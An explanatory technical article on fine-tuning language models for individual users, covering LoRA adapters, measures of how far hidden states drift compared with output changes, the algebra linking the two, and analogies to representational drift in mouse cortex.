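# Fine-tuning a language model for each user: how far its internal representations drift compared with its outputs

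## Per-user training and the measures of internal and surface change

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model already trained on a large, general body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. The examples may come from a profession, a company or one person. When they come from one person, and the training repeats as that person writes more, the model gradually diverges from the one everybody else uses.

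Fine-tuning a model for one user can change both the text it writes and the numbers it computes to produce that text, and the two need not change by similar amounts. Most direct measurements of both date from 2025 and 2026. Many come from preprints that used a single training run or a small model, so it helps to know exactly what each measure captures before looking at the results.

### From hidden states to the next token

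A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

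A hidden state, or internal representation, is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token position. Llama-2-7B, an open model used repeatedly in personalization research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

The output head comes last. It is a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it multiplies the final hidden state h, sometimes with a constant offset b:

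z = Uh + b

The entries of z are the logits, one score per possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

Internal drift is the change in a model's hidden states on the same fixed input before and after training. Surface change is the change in the model's outputs, measured by the next-token probabilities, the generated text, or the text's task scores. Drift is measured from the base model, which here means the model before per-user or domain training.

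### Ways of fitting a model to a person

The cheapest way to personalize a model is to leave its weights unchanged and put information about the user into the prompt, such as past messages, a written profile, or the few old documents that a search system finds most relevant to the current request (retrieval). Commercial products already do this. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems with a persistent memory that carries user information across sessions. Internal drift on a fixed input is zero because the weights are the same. In real conversations, hidden states differ between users only because their prompts differ.

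Per-user training puts information about the user into the model's weights. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that prompts can steer surface behaviour but cannot easily reshape the reasoning underneath, while training modifies behaviour more deeply. Measuring hidden states is one way to check this claim about internals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists three drawbacks of training: it needs a lot of data from each user, it can overfit to that user's patterns, and it takes far more computation than prompting or retrieval.

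One form of training gives each user a private set of extra weights, called an adapter. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, did this with Llama-2-7B for the most active users in a public benchmark, about 100 of them on most tasks. The benchmark's tasks include tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines in a given journalist's style. Average history length ranged from 56 items per user for film tagging to 960 for product ratings. Tan and colleagues also combined the adapters with retrieval or a user profile, and these combinations generally scored best.

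Alternatively, a developer can tune a single model on the pooled data of many people or a whole domain. Tan and colleagues did this before they trained the private adapters. They trained the model on the other users' data, so that it learned the task in general, and merged the result into the weights. The drift of a user's model from the original Llama-2-7B therefore includes the changes from the pooled stage. A study of per-user training should use the pooled model as its base, because the drift from that model is the user's own contribution.

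Finally, training can continue indefinitely. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one adapter on three sets of 500 examples in turn, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. They present this as a simulation of personalization on a laptop, although the data come from public tests (central-bank statements, school science questions, arithmetic) rather than users' messages. A developer can instead merge each adapter into the model's weights after training and start a new one for the next batch.

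### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each user would need a complete copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets around this, and it is the method behind most of the private adapters in this literature. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction beside them. Take a weight matrix W₀, which turns an input vector x into W₀x. With LoRA the matrix's output becomes

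W₀x + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices. A compresses x to a few numbers, and B expands those few numbers back to full length. How many numbers there are in the middle is the rank. Training adjusts A and B and nothing else, and the pair is the LoRA adapter.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in an adapter as the rank times the sum of the input and output sizes. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter on it has 8 × 4,096 weights in A and the same number in B, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the original.

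In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the private adapters of Tan and colleagues, with adapters on two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers. Each user's adapters have 4.19 million weights, which matches rank 8 on 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, and take up 8.39 megabytes. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues put the storage for a hundred fully tuned copies at about 35 terabytes, compared with about 354 gigabytes for one copy with a hundred adapters. A server can keep the large model in memory and swap adapters as users come and go.

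Hu and colleagues start LoRA's matrix A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the base model before training. All drift therefore comes from training. They also multiply the correction BA by a constant divided by the rank. Paula and colleagues set that factor to 2, and Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, sets it to 4. Hu and colleagues point out that, with the usual optimizer, changing the constant has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Two LoRA runs on the same data can therefore have quite different effective learning rates, so a drift figure reported without its training settings is weak evidence about LoRA in general.

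An adapter can have few weights and still have a large effect. A rank-8 correction can change the output of its matrix in only eight directions, but the formula doesn't limit the size of the change. The changed output then becomes part of the input to every later layer, including layers that have no adapter.

### Why the input must stay the same

Suppose a tester asks the base model and the tuned model for a paragraph about rain and compares their hidden states as they write. The two texts have probably diverged by the tenth word. From then on, the hidden states differ because both the weights and the words differ, and no calculation on the hidden states alone can separate the two effects. Even an unaltered model would show large "drift" between a paragraph about rain and one about snow.

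Researchers therefore feed both models identical tokens and compare the hidden states at the same layer and position. To compare hidden states within an answer, they use teacher forcing, which means supplying a reference answer token by token regardless of what the model would have written. With LoRA, the comparison needs only one copy of the model because the adapter can be switched off, which is how Paula and colleagues got their baseline.

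Wu trained a 48-layer model on seven word-inflection tasks in a row, each in a different language (Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian and so on). After every task, Wu ran the model on the same 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems, none of which appeared in the training, and recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and at four points in the reference answer. The measured drift depended heavily on the position. For one adapter trained through all seven tasks, drift on the mathematics problems was 97% at the last prompt token and between 50% and 63% inside the answer.

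Wu also distinguishes two kinds of drift by the inputs used to measure them. Drift on general inputs is the change since the base model on material that no update trained on, such as those mathematics problems. Drift on learned-task inputs is the change on held-out examples of a task the model learned earlier, such as Navajo, measured from the point when it had just learned that task. A measure of forgetting that started from the base model would wrongly include the changes that learning Navajo made to the hidden states on Navajo words.

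### Relative drift and cosine similarity

For a single input, relative drift is the length of the change in the hidden state divided by the length of the original hidden state. For an original vector k and a new vector k′, this is ‖k′ − k‖ / ‖k‖, where the double bars mean length. A value of 10% means the vector's tip has moved by a tenth of the vector's original length. For a set of inputs, Wu adds up the squared lengths of the changes, divides by the sum of the squared original lengths, and takes the square root.

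Pooling this way gives more weight to inputs whose hidden states have large norms, and it lets a minority of inputs with large drift raise the overall figure. In one of Wu's conditions, the pooled drift on the mathematics problems was 26%, but the median problem moved by 13%, and one problem in twenty moved by more than 58%. Relative drift also treats all directions alike, although the output head responds more strongly to some directions than to others. Because relative drift measures only how far the hidden states moved, a drift of 26% does not mean that the model has lost 26% of anything.

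Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling the length of a hidden state leaves its cosine with the original at 1, although its relative drift is 100%.

An exact identity connects the two measures. The squared length of a difference expands like the square in school algebra:

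‖k′ − k‖² = ‖k′‖² + ‖k‖² − 2‖k′‖‖k‖c

where c is the cosine. Divide by ‖k‖² and write r for the ratio of the new length to the old. The right-hand side becomes r² + 1 − 2rc, and regrouping gives

squared relative drift = (r − 1)² + 2r(1 − c)

The term (r − 1)² is the part of the squared relative drift due to a change in length, and 2r(1 − c) is the part due to a change in direction. If the length stays the same, r is 1 and the relative drift is the square root of 2(1 − c). For example, a cosine c of 0.96 gives a relative drift of √0.08, or about 0.28.

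If a hidden state keeps the same length and has a cosine of 0.96 with its former self, it has moved by 28% of that length. The same change can therefore be accurately described as leaving the direction nearly identical or as moving the representation by more than a quarter of its length. The table gives the distances for other cosines, also assuming equal lengths.

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Relative drift |
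|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% |
| 0.96 | 16.3° | 28% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 45% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 100% |
| 0 | 90° | 141% |

The mismatch comes from how the cosine behaves near 1. For small angles, relative drift grows in proportion to the angle, but the cosine's shortfall from 1 grows with the angle's square, so the cosine barely changes at first. Readers who treat a cosine of 0.96 as a score out of one will underestimate the movement.

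Wu's measurements fit this pattern. The condition with 26% pooled drift had a mean cosine of 0.966, and the hidden states kept their overall length to within 1%. Wu warns against averaging the drift percentages of separate inputs and putting the result into the identity, which holds for one vector at a time. For example, two inputs might have hidden states of equal length, one of which doesn't move while the other turns until its cosine is 0.92, a drift of 40%. The mean cosine is then 0.96 and the pooled drift is 28%, consistent with the table, but the plain average of the two drifts is 20%. Two studies of the same model could therefore report 28% and 20% only because they averaged differently.

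Both measures can also understate changes in a vector's smaller coordinates when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 100 and the other 4,095 together have length 10. If all 4,095 change sign, the cosine is still 0.98 and the relative drift is only 20%. If those 4,095 coordinates held the information about the user, both scores would show little change even though that information had been reversed.

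### Comparing arrangements with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a whole set of inputs, rather than comparing individual vectors. It was developed for a different problem, comparing networks that were trained separately. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that the neurons of two such networks have no natural correspondence. The 17th number in one network's hidden state has nothing to do with the 17th in the other's, so subtracting one vector from the other would be meaningless. But it is still possible to check whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other.

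The calculation starts with the hidden states of n inputs. Take the dot product of every hidden state with every other one, which gives a table K of n by n numbers for the base model. Do the same for the tuned model to get a table L. Then centre both tables by removing their row and column averages, which gives K̄ and L̄. *RL's Razor* (2025) writes the score as

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

This measure is also a cosine, taken between two tables that the formula treats as long vectors. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives its range as 0 to 1 and notes that it stays the same when all hidden states are multiplied by the same constant or rotated together.

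Those exemptions make sense for two unrelated networks. They are a weakness when comparing one network before and after fine-tuning, because the 17th number in a hidden state still corresponds to the 17th, and a frozen output head multiplies each number by the same weights as before. If a single rotation turns every hidden state at right angles to its old position, CKA stays at 1, though the relative drift is 141% and the logits may be unrecognisable. CKA also stays at 1 if training adds the same vector to every hidden state, because centring removes that vector, however long it is. A user's training could plausibly do something close to that by pushing all of the model's states towards a certain tone.

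For the first of these reasons, Wu reports CKA only as a secondary statistic. In Wu's data, CKA and relative drift rank two training methods in opposite orders.

### Probes and feature dictionaries

None of the scores so far shows what changed. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one chosen property from a hidden state, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers can train a probe on the base model's hidden states and apply it unchanged to the tuned model, which tests whether the property still lies along the same direction. They can also train a new probe on the tuned model, which tests whether the information is still there in any linear form. The two tests can give different results, so researchers have to state which one they ran. Wu cites work by Davari and colleagues in which probes found much less forgetting than the loss of accuracy suggested. A probe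 only tests for the property it was trained to predict, and its success does not prove that the model uses the information when it writes.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not have to choose the property in advance. An SAE is a small, separate network trained on a model's hidden states. It re-expresses each hidden state as a sum of features, which are directions in the space of hidden states that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but a penalty during training keeps all but a few at zero for any given token. Researchers then name a feature, such as "legal language" or "apologies", by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

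To compare a base model with a tuned one, researchers can run the same text through both models, pass their hidden states through the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), and see which features grow stronger or weaker. This comparison can miss changes because the sum of the SAE's features never reproduces a hidden state perfectly, and a change in the remainder doesn't show up under any feature. An SAE trained on the base model also has no feature for a direction that the user's training created. A change in that direction ends up in the remainder or spreads over features that have little to do with it.

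A crosscoder is a dictionary that researchers train on two models at once. Each feature has a single activation for a given token but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction has a sizeable norm in both models, they share the feature. If the norm is close to zero in the base model, fine-tuning may have added the feature. When both models have the feature, the cosine similarity between its two directions shows whether the direction has rotated. People still label the features by interpreting examples, as they do for an ordinary SAE, and a feature can change without affecting the text.

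### Measuring the surface

The internal and output measures have different units, and no conversion exists between them. A relative drift of 26% can't be compared directly with a change of 0.1 in the model's loss, so saying that a model's internals moved more than its outputs is meaningless on its own. The comparison becomes meaningful when researchers track both measures across many checkpoints or training methods and check whether they rise together or one rises while the other stays the same.

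Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the most sensitive of the common surface measures, since it takes in the probability of every token in the vocabulary. With p₀ for the base model's probabilities and p for the tuned model's, it is the sum over all tokens of

p × log(p / p₀)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If the base model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.11 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives about 0.10, so a study has to state which direction it used. Paula and colleagues take the tuned model's probabilities as p, as here, and average the result over a fixed reference set that they keep out of all training. KL divergence cannot distinguish improvement from harm. It also covers only the positions measured,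 usually the first token after the prompt, and small shifts there may or may not add up over a long answer.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is narrower because it depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a reference answer. It is the negative logarithm of each of those probabilities, averaged over the answer, and ordinary fine-tuning reduces it. A fall in NLL means that the reference answer has become more probable. In the example, if the correct token is the one with probability 0.1, NLL does not change, even though a fifth of the total probability has moved between the other two tokens.

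Task accuracy is even coarser, because it measures only whether the final answer is right. It does not capture the logit margin, which is how far the correct next token's score exceeds a rival token's. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, training can shrink this margin from 5 to 0.1 without changing accuracy. The next small update may then flip the answer. Open-ended writing often has no right answer, so Tan and colleagues instead scored the word overlap between the model's headline or title and the one the user had written.

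Two surface measures of the same model can change to very different degrees. Paula and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 0.8B in three stages and averaged the results over three runs. Between the second and third stages, the model's KL divergence from the base model on the reference set rose from 0.37 to 3.27, while its average accuracy on the three tasks fell from 0.610 to 0.591.

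## Why internal change need not show in the output: the mathematics

Per-user adapters usually do not change the output head. The ones that Sui and colleagues rebuilt, for example, act only on attention matrices. With the head fixed, a few lines of algebra, most of them given by Wu, relate internal drift to changes in the output.

### From drift to logits

Let h be the hidden state that enters the head before a user's training, and h′ the one for the same input afterwards. The drift is e = h′ − h. The logits are Uh + b before training and Uh′ + b after it, so subtracting gives

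z′ − z = Ue

This holds exactly for drift of any size. The logits change only if the final hidden state changes, but even a large change in that state can have little effect on which token is chosen. If training also changed the head, the difference in logits would be U′e + (U′ − U)h plus any change in b, and the output could change without any drift.

Many models normalise the final hidden state just before the head, and h here means the vector after that step. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a drift that raises all the logits by 2 leaves the probabilities the same. Hardly any drift does exactly that, because a typical head has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns. In practice, "no surface change" means that the probabilities changed very little or that the top token stayed the same.

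### When a token changes

Take the correct next token y and a rival c, whose rows in the head are u_y and u_c. The margin of y over c is the difference between their logits. Applying the identity to both rows gives

new margin = old margin + (u_y − u_c) · e

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Only the part of the drift that lies along the difference between the two rows affects the margin. The rival overtakes when drift in the unfavourable direction has used up the whole lead.

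For a small example, suppose there are two tokens and the hidden state has two coordinates. The correct token's row is (0.5, 0) and the rival's is (−0.5, 0), so the row difference is (1, 0). With a hidden state of (0.2, 3) and no offset, the logits are 0.1 and −0.1 and the margin is 0.2. The table compares two drifts, and its last column gives a limit on the change in loss, derived below.

| Drift | Relative drift | New margin | Probability of correct token | Change in NLL | Limit on that change |
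|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | about 100% | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 3 |
| (−0.3, 0) | about 10% | −0.1 | 0.475 | +0.146 | 0.3 |

The drift ten times as long does nothing, because both rows have a zero in the second coordinate. The short one flips the token.

A real vocabulary has many tokens, and drift that leaves the correct token ahead of one competitor may let another overtake it. If we add a third token with the row (−0.5, 0.05) to the example, its logit starts at 0.05, below the correct token's 0.1. The drift of (0, 3) raises it to 0.2, and the third token then has the highest logit.

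Wu converts each margin into a distance by dividing it by the length of the row difference. The smallest of these distances is a safe radius. Drift shorter than this cannot change the top token in any direction, and longer drift may not change it either. The closest token by this measure isn't always the runner-up. A token that trails by 0.2, with a row difference of length 0.1, needs a drift of at least 2 to tie with the top token, while one that trails by 1, with a row difference of length 2, needs only 0.5. If the drift stays inside the safe radius at every position of an answer, including the end marker, a model that always picks the top token will write the same answer as before.

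Direction matters far more in a hidden state of realistic size. Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates, each of size 1, and the row difference has 4,096 entries, each of size 0.1. Training shifts every coordinate by 0.01, a relative drift of 1%. If every shift has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the row difference, the contributions add up and the margin falls by 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 4.1. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the margin typically changes by about 0.06. The same 1% drift can therefore erase a large margin or have no visible effect. Because e is an input to the algebra, researchers have to measure the drift's actual size and direction in trained models to find out which happens.

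### What drift does to the loss

The NLL of a correct token depends on all the logits at once. Its slope with respect to them is a vector with the entry p_c for each wrong token c and p_y − 1 for the correct one. This vector's length never exceeds √2, the value it has when the model is certain of one wrong token. Write ‖U‖ for the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector. Then

|change in NLL| ≤ √2 ‖U‖ ‖e‖

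The same limit holds for the average loss over a set of inputs, with the root mean square of the drift lengths in place of ‖e‖. The drift and the loss must be measured on the same inputs. Wu notes that drift on general inputs puts no limit on how much a model forgets of a task it learned earlier, unless one assumes that representations drift similarly on that task's inputs.

The limit is very loose. In the example, √2 ‖U‖ equals 1, so the drift of length 3 could have changed the loss by up to 3, but the loss did not change. With larger numbers, the limit soon stops being informative. For a hidden state of length 100 and a head that stretches vectors by a factor of up to 5 (both invented for illustration), a drift of 1% allows the loss to change by about 7, enough to lower a token's probability from 1 to roughly one in a thousand.

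An approximation for small drift keeps the direction:

change in NLL ≈ g · e + ½V

Here g is the average of all the head's rows, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's row. V is the variance of the logit changes under the same weights. For the drift of (−0.3, 0), the formula's two terms are 0.135 and 0.011, and their sum matches the exact value of 0.146. If the model is nearly certain of the correct token, the average row almost equals that token's row, so g is close to zero and small drift in any direction barely affects the loss. For small drift, ½V also approximates the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities.

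Gradient descent lowers the loss by pushing the final hidden state against g. On the user's own text, training therefore pushes the drift towards directions that change the head's output. The training objective does not favour these directions on unrelated inputs, where drift is a by-product of shared weights. So a given amount of drift may affect the output more on text like the user's than on other text, but this is an untested conjecture.

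### Which inputs an update disturbs

An update D to a weight matrix (BA, in the case of LoRA) adds Dx to the matrix's output on an input x. Any such update splits into separate pieces. Each piece reads the input along one direction v, scales the result by a factor σ, and writes it in an output direction at right angles to those of the other pieces. The update's rank is the number of pieces. The size of the disturbance is

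‖Dx‖² = sum over the pieces of σ² (v · x)²

The rank of an update is only the number of terms in the sum. How much each term changes the output on old inputs depends on its scale and on how strongly those inputs project onto its reading direction. A rank-1 update that reads along (1, 0) with a scale of 1 changes the output by 10 on the input (10, 0) and leaves it unchanged on (0, 10). A rank-2 update that reads along both axes with a scale of 0.1 changes the output by 1 on each input. If the model's existing knowledge depends on inputs like (10, 0), the rank-2 update disturbs it a tenth as much as the rank-1 update.

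AlphaEdit, a method for editing individual facts in a model, relies on this formula. It restricts the update to directions along which the protected inputs have no component. Wu points out that this preserves the matrix's output only if those inputs stay the same, and they drift if an earlier layer has changed.

Rank limits what repeated updates can achieve. When a developer keeps training a single rank-r adapter, the accumulated change to each matrix never exceeds rank r. If the old and new material together need more than r directions, the adapter can fit the new material only by losing some of its fit to the old. Merging a fresh adapter into the weights after each of t rounds raises the limit to t times r, although training may not use the extra rank well.

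Eventually the updates have to overlap. If m updates span only q dimensions, and m is larger than q, the average squared cosine between pairs of them is at least (m − q) / (q(m − 1)). For 100 updates in 10 dimensions, that minimum is 0.09, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.3 in magnitude. The cosines can be positive or negative, so later updates could reinforce earlier ones or undo them.

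### How drift passes through the layers

The logit identity applies only at the head. In an earlier layer, what happens to drift depends on all the layers above. Let F be a layer before training and F′ the same layer after it. Let K be the hidden states that originally entered the layer, for the whole token sequence, and E their drift. The drift that leaves the layer is exactly the sum of two parts:

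created = F′(K) − F(K)

carried = F′(K + E) − F′(K)

Created drift comes from the change in the layer's own weights, and carried drift comes from the change in its input. K has to cover the whole sequence because attention brings in hidden states from earlier positions.

Simple multiplication shows how created and carried drift combine. Suppose the first layer of a base model doubles its input and the second triples it, so that 1 becomes 2 and then 6. After training, the layers multiply by 2.1 and 2.9. The first layer now gives 2.1, a drift of 5%, all of it created in that layer. In the second layer, the created drift is 2.9 × 2 − 6 = −0.2 and the carried drift is 2.9 × 0.1 = 0.29. These mostly cancel, so the output is 6.09, a drift of only 1.5%, which is smaller than the percentage change in either layer's multiplier.

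Drift curves across layers are therefore easy to misread. A layer with no adapter can have large drift that comes entirely from earlier layers. A fall in drift from one layer to the next doesn't show that training left the later layer unchanged. Wu warns against treating the difference in drift between neighbouring layers as the contribution of either layer.

Wu also derives an upper limit on the drift in the top layer by multiplying the drift created in each layer by the stretch factors of all the layers above it, then adding up the results. Over 30 layers, a disturbance grows to about 4.3 times its original size if each layer stretches it by 5%, and falls to about a fifth if each layer shrinks it by 5%. The limit does not account for cancellation, so the actual drift can be much smaller.

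LoRA can create drift in every adapted layer and on almost any input, because all inputs pass through the adapted matrices. Wu compares it with a method that trains only a lookup table, which the model reads at its second layer. If the model reads no changed rows for an input, the hidden states and logits for that input stay exactly the same.

### When successive updates add up

A model that keeps training on one user's messages accumulates drift over many updates. For a fixed input, the total drift e is the sum of the changes v₁, v₂, … that the individual updates caused. Its squared length is

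‖e‖² = sum of all ‖v_j‖² + 2 × sum over all pairs of v_a · v_b

How fast drift grows depends on the angles between the updates. If 100 updates each move the hidden state by 1% of its original length, and all point the same way, the total drift is 100%. If they are all at right angles to one another, the dot products between them are zero and the total drift is √100 times 1%, or 10%. If each update reverses the one before, the hidden state ends where it began. A random walk of 100 such updates gives a drift of about 10%, because independent random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

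Wu summarises the pairs in one ratio, the squared total drift divided by the sum of the squared individual changes. A ratio above 1 means net reinforcement, and a ratio below 1 means net cancellation. Wu measured a ratio below 1 for every method in the study. The updates need not be at right angles for the ratio to equal 1, since reinforcement in some pairs can balance cancellation in others. Per-user training could plausibly produce either net reinforcement or net cancellation. Text from someone who always writes about the same things may push the model in the same direction each time, though the push should weaken as the model learns to predict that person's text.

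Changes to the margin add up in the same way, with increases and decreases offsetting each other. If each update takes 0.045 off a margin of 0.2, the first four leave accuracy unchanged and the fifth changes the output token, although each update moves the hidden state by the same amount.

### The near-linear account of fine-tuning

Everything so far starts from a known drift. To predict what training on one example will do to the output on a different input, theorists often treat the model as linear in its weights. Let f(x) be one output of the model, such as a logit, and ∇f(x) its gradient, the list of how sensitive that output is to each weight. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, speak of kernel behaviour when two conditions hold. The change in output must be close to the gradient times the change in weights, and the gradient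 must stay close to its value before training. One step of gradient descent on an example x′ then changes the output on x by approximately

−η χ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here η is the learning rate, χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′, and K is the neural tangent kernel. A user's message affects the model's answer to another prompt only to the extent that the two gradients overlap. Because weight changes add, the effects of successive updates on the output also add, and their order matters only through its effect on χ.

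In this regime the output can change usefully while the model's way of responding to inputs stays almost fixed. This is the reverse of large internal drift with no change in the output. It can happen because, as in the 4,096-coordinate example, many tiny shifts in the right directions add up to a large change in a logit. However, the condition on gradients concerns sensitivities to weights, not hidden states, so it does not measure internal drift.

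Malladi and colleagues tested the account on RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks in a text rather than continuing it. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and phrased each task as a blank to fill, such as "It was ___" after a film review. Predictions from the kernel alone came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of those also showed kernel behaviour. The thresholds were lenient, since the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if its average relative change stayed below 2.0.

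Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model has little left to change. A question-sorting task whose prompt was little more than a colon showed no kernel behaviour. The kernel worked well on a news-sorting task, but the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned model was too large for the approximation to hold during training. They also proved that LoRA with a large enough rank nearly preserves the kernel of full fine-tuning, if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent shows kernel behaviour. Their theory covers Adam, the more common optimizer, only in the early stage of training.

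Penalizing distance from the original weights can keep a fine-tuned model closer to its linear approximation. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base with such a penalty. On a sentiment task, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and its linear approximation from 0.54 to 0.43, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. Penalties of 1 or less did not bring the two closer on that task. The learning rate also matters. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel barely rotated over 50 passes through the training data at ordinary learning rates, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, but that training broke down at a rate of 0.02, a hundred times the paper's standard setting.

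Larger training runs can take a model far outside the linear regime. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared six publicly released models with linear approximations built around each model's starting point. Two came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and their KL divergences from the approximation were 12.7 and 17.9. The other four came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones, and their divergences were between 0.04 and 0.13. The six models also differ in training data and amount of training, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the method. In a separate experiment, they found that the approximation began to fail for reinforcement learning too when training went on for long enough.

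Per-user training is usually supervised, as it was for the two models that fit worst, but it uses far less data. None of these four studies tested adapters built from one person's history, so it is unclear how long a user's successive updates would stay close to linear.

### Representational drift in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for changes in neural activity over days or weeks while an animal's behaviour stays the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes the landmark study, by Driscoll and colleagues. Their mice had learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly, but individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex still changed which places in the maze they responded to most. Decoders, statistical models that read information out of neural activity, did worse the further a day was from the one they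 were trained on.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), a primary study of the same brain area, discusses an explanation that closely parallels the margin identity. Activity may drift in a "null coding space", at right angles to the directions that carry the relevant information. This is possible because many neurons carry overlapping information. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some decoders got worse, and a decoder would have kept working if all the drift lay in directions it ignores.

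Perhaps the brain areas that read a drifting signal adjust to it. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that an adaptive readout can stay more stable when drift comes in abrupt jumps that affect a few cells at a time. Recordings from mouse cortex did not fit a Gaussian random walk, in which small changes spread over all cells. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), earlier work found that drift within a region is consistent with a rotation of the whole population code, which preserves the distances between its states. A frozen output head in a language model cannot adapt to such a rotation, so only the trainable layers below it could compensate.

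The cause and purpose of drift in the brain are also unsettled. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists proposals that drift is a fault the brain must compensate for, that it helps with continual learning, and that it marks when an experience took place. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes a mechanism that needs no change in the connections between neurons. The equivalent in a language model would be drift with fixed weights. Some neural codes do not seem to drift at all. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (2024) cites stable responses in sensory cortex and part of the hippocampus.

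Some of the apparent drift may come from variation in the animal's state, such as its level of arousal, and not from its neural code. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) examined how much this variation contributes to the changes in neural activity. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) found that such variation could not explain its results, because neurons' preferred orientations still drifted after the researchers excluded the half of the changes that running and arousal had affected most. Experiments on language models avoid this problem by keeping the input fixed.

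## Comparing whole layers before and after training

Much of the early work on internal drift compared the layers of BERT, a 2018 model from Google that fills in masked words, before and after fine-tuning. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant and colleagues (2020) used a measure related to CKA. Most of the change was in the layers nearest the output, and those nearest the input hardly changed. How many layers changed depended on the task. Training on grammatical parsing altered BERT from about layer 5 of 12 upward, while training on question answering left it close to the original through layer 7.

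Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, confirmed the pattern and found that even the higher layers kept much of their original arrangement, with a correlation above 0.5 before and after fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues had already suspected that the top layers get the largest updates because gradients shrink on their way down from the output.

### The depth profile in generative models

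In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They used the developers' checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning, and picked these families because no other alignment stage came between the two checkpoints. For each benchmark they took 1,000 test inputs, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each input, and computed CKA at every layer.

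In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. CKA ignores shifts in the average hidden state, which moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 at the top. These distances are absolute, and hidden states grow much larger in the top fifth of the network, so part of the jump may be due to that growth. The checkpoints come from general instruction tuning, which uses far more data than one person's history, so the figures are weak evidence of how far one user's adapter would drift.

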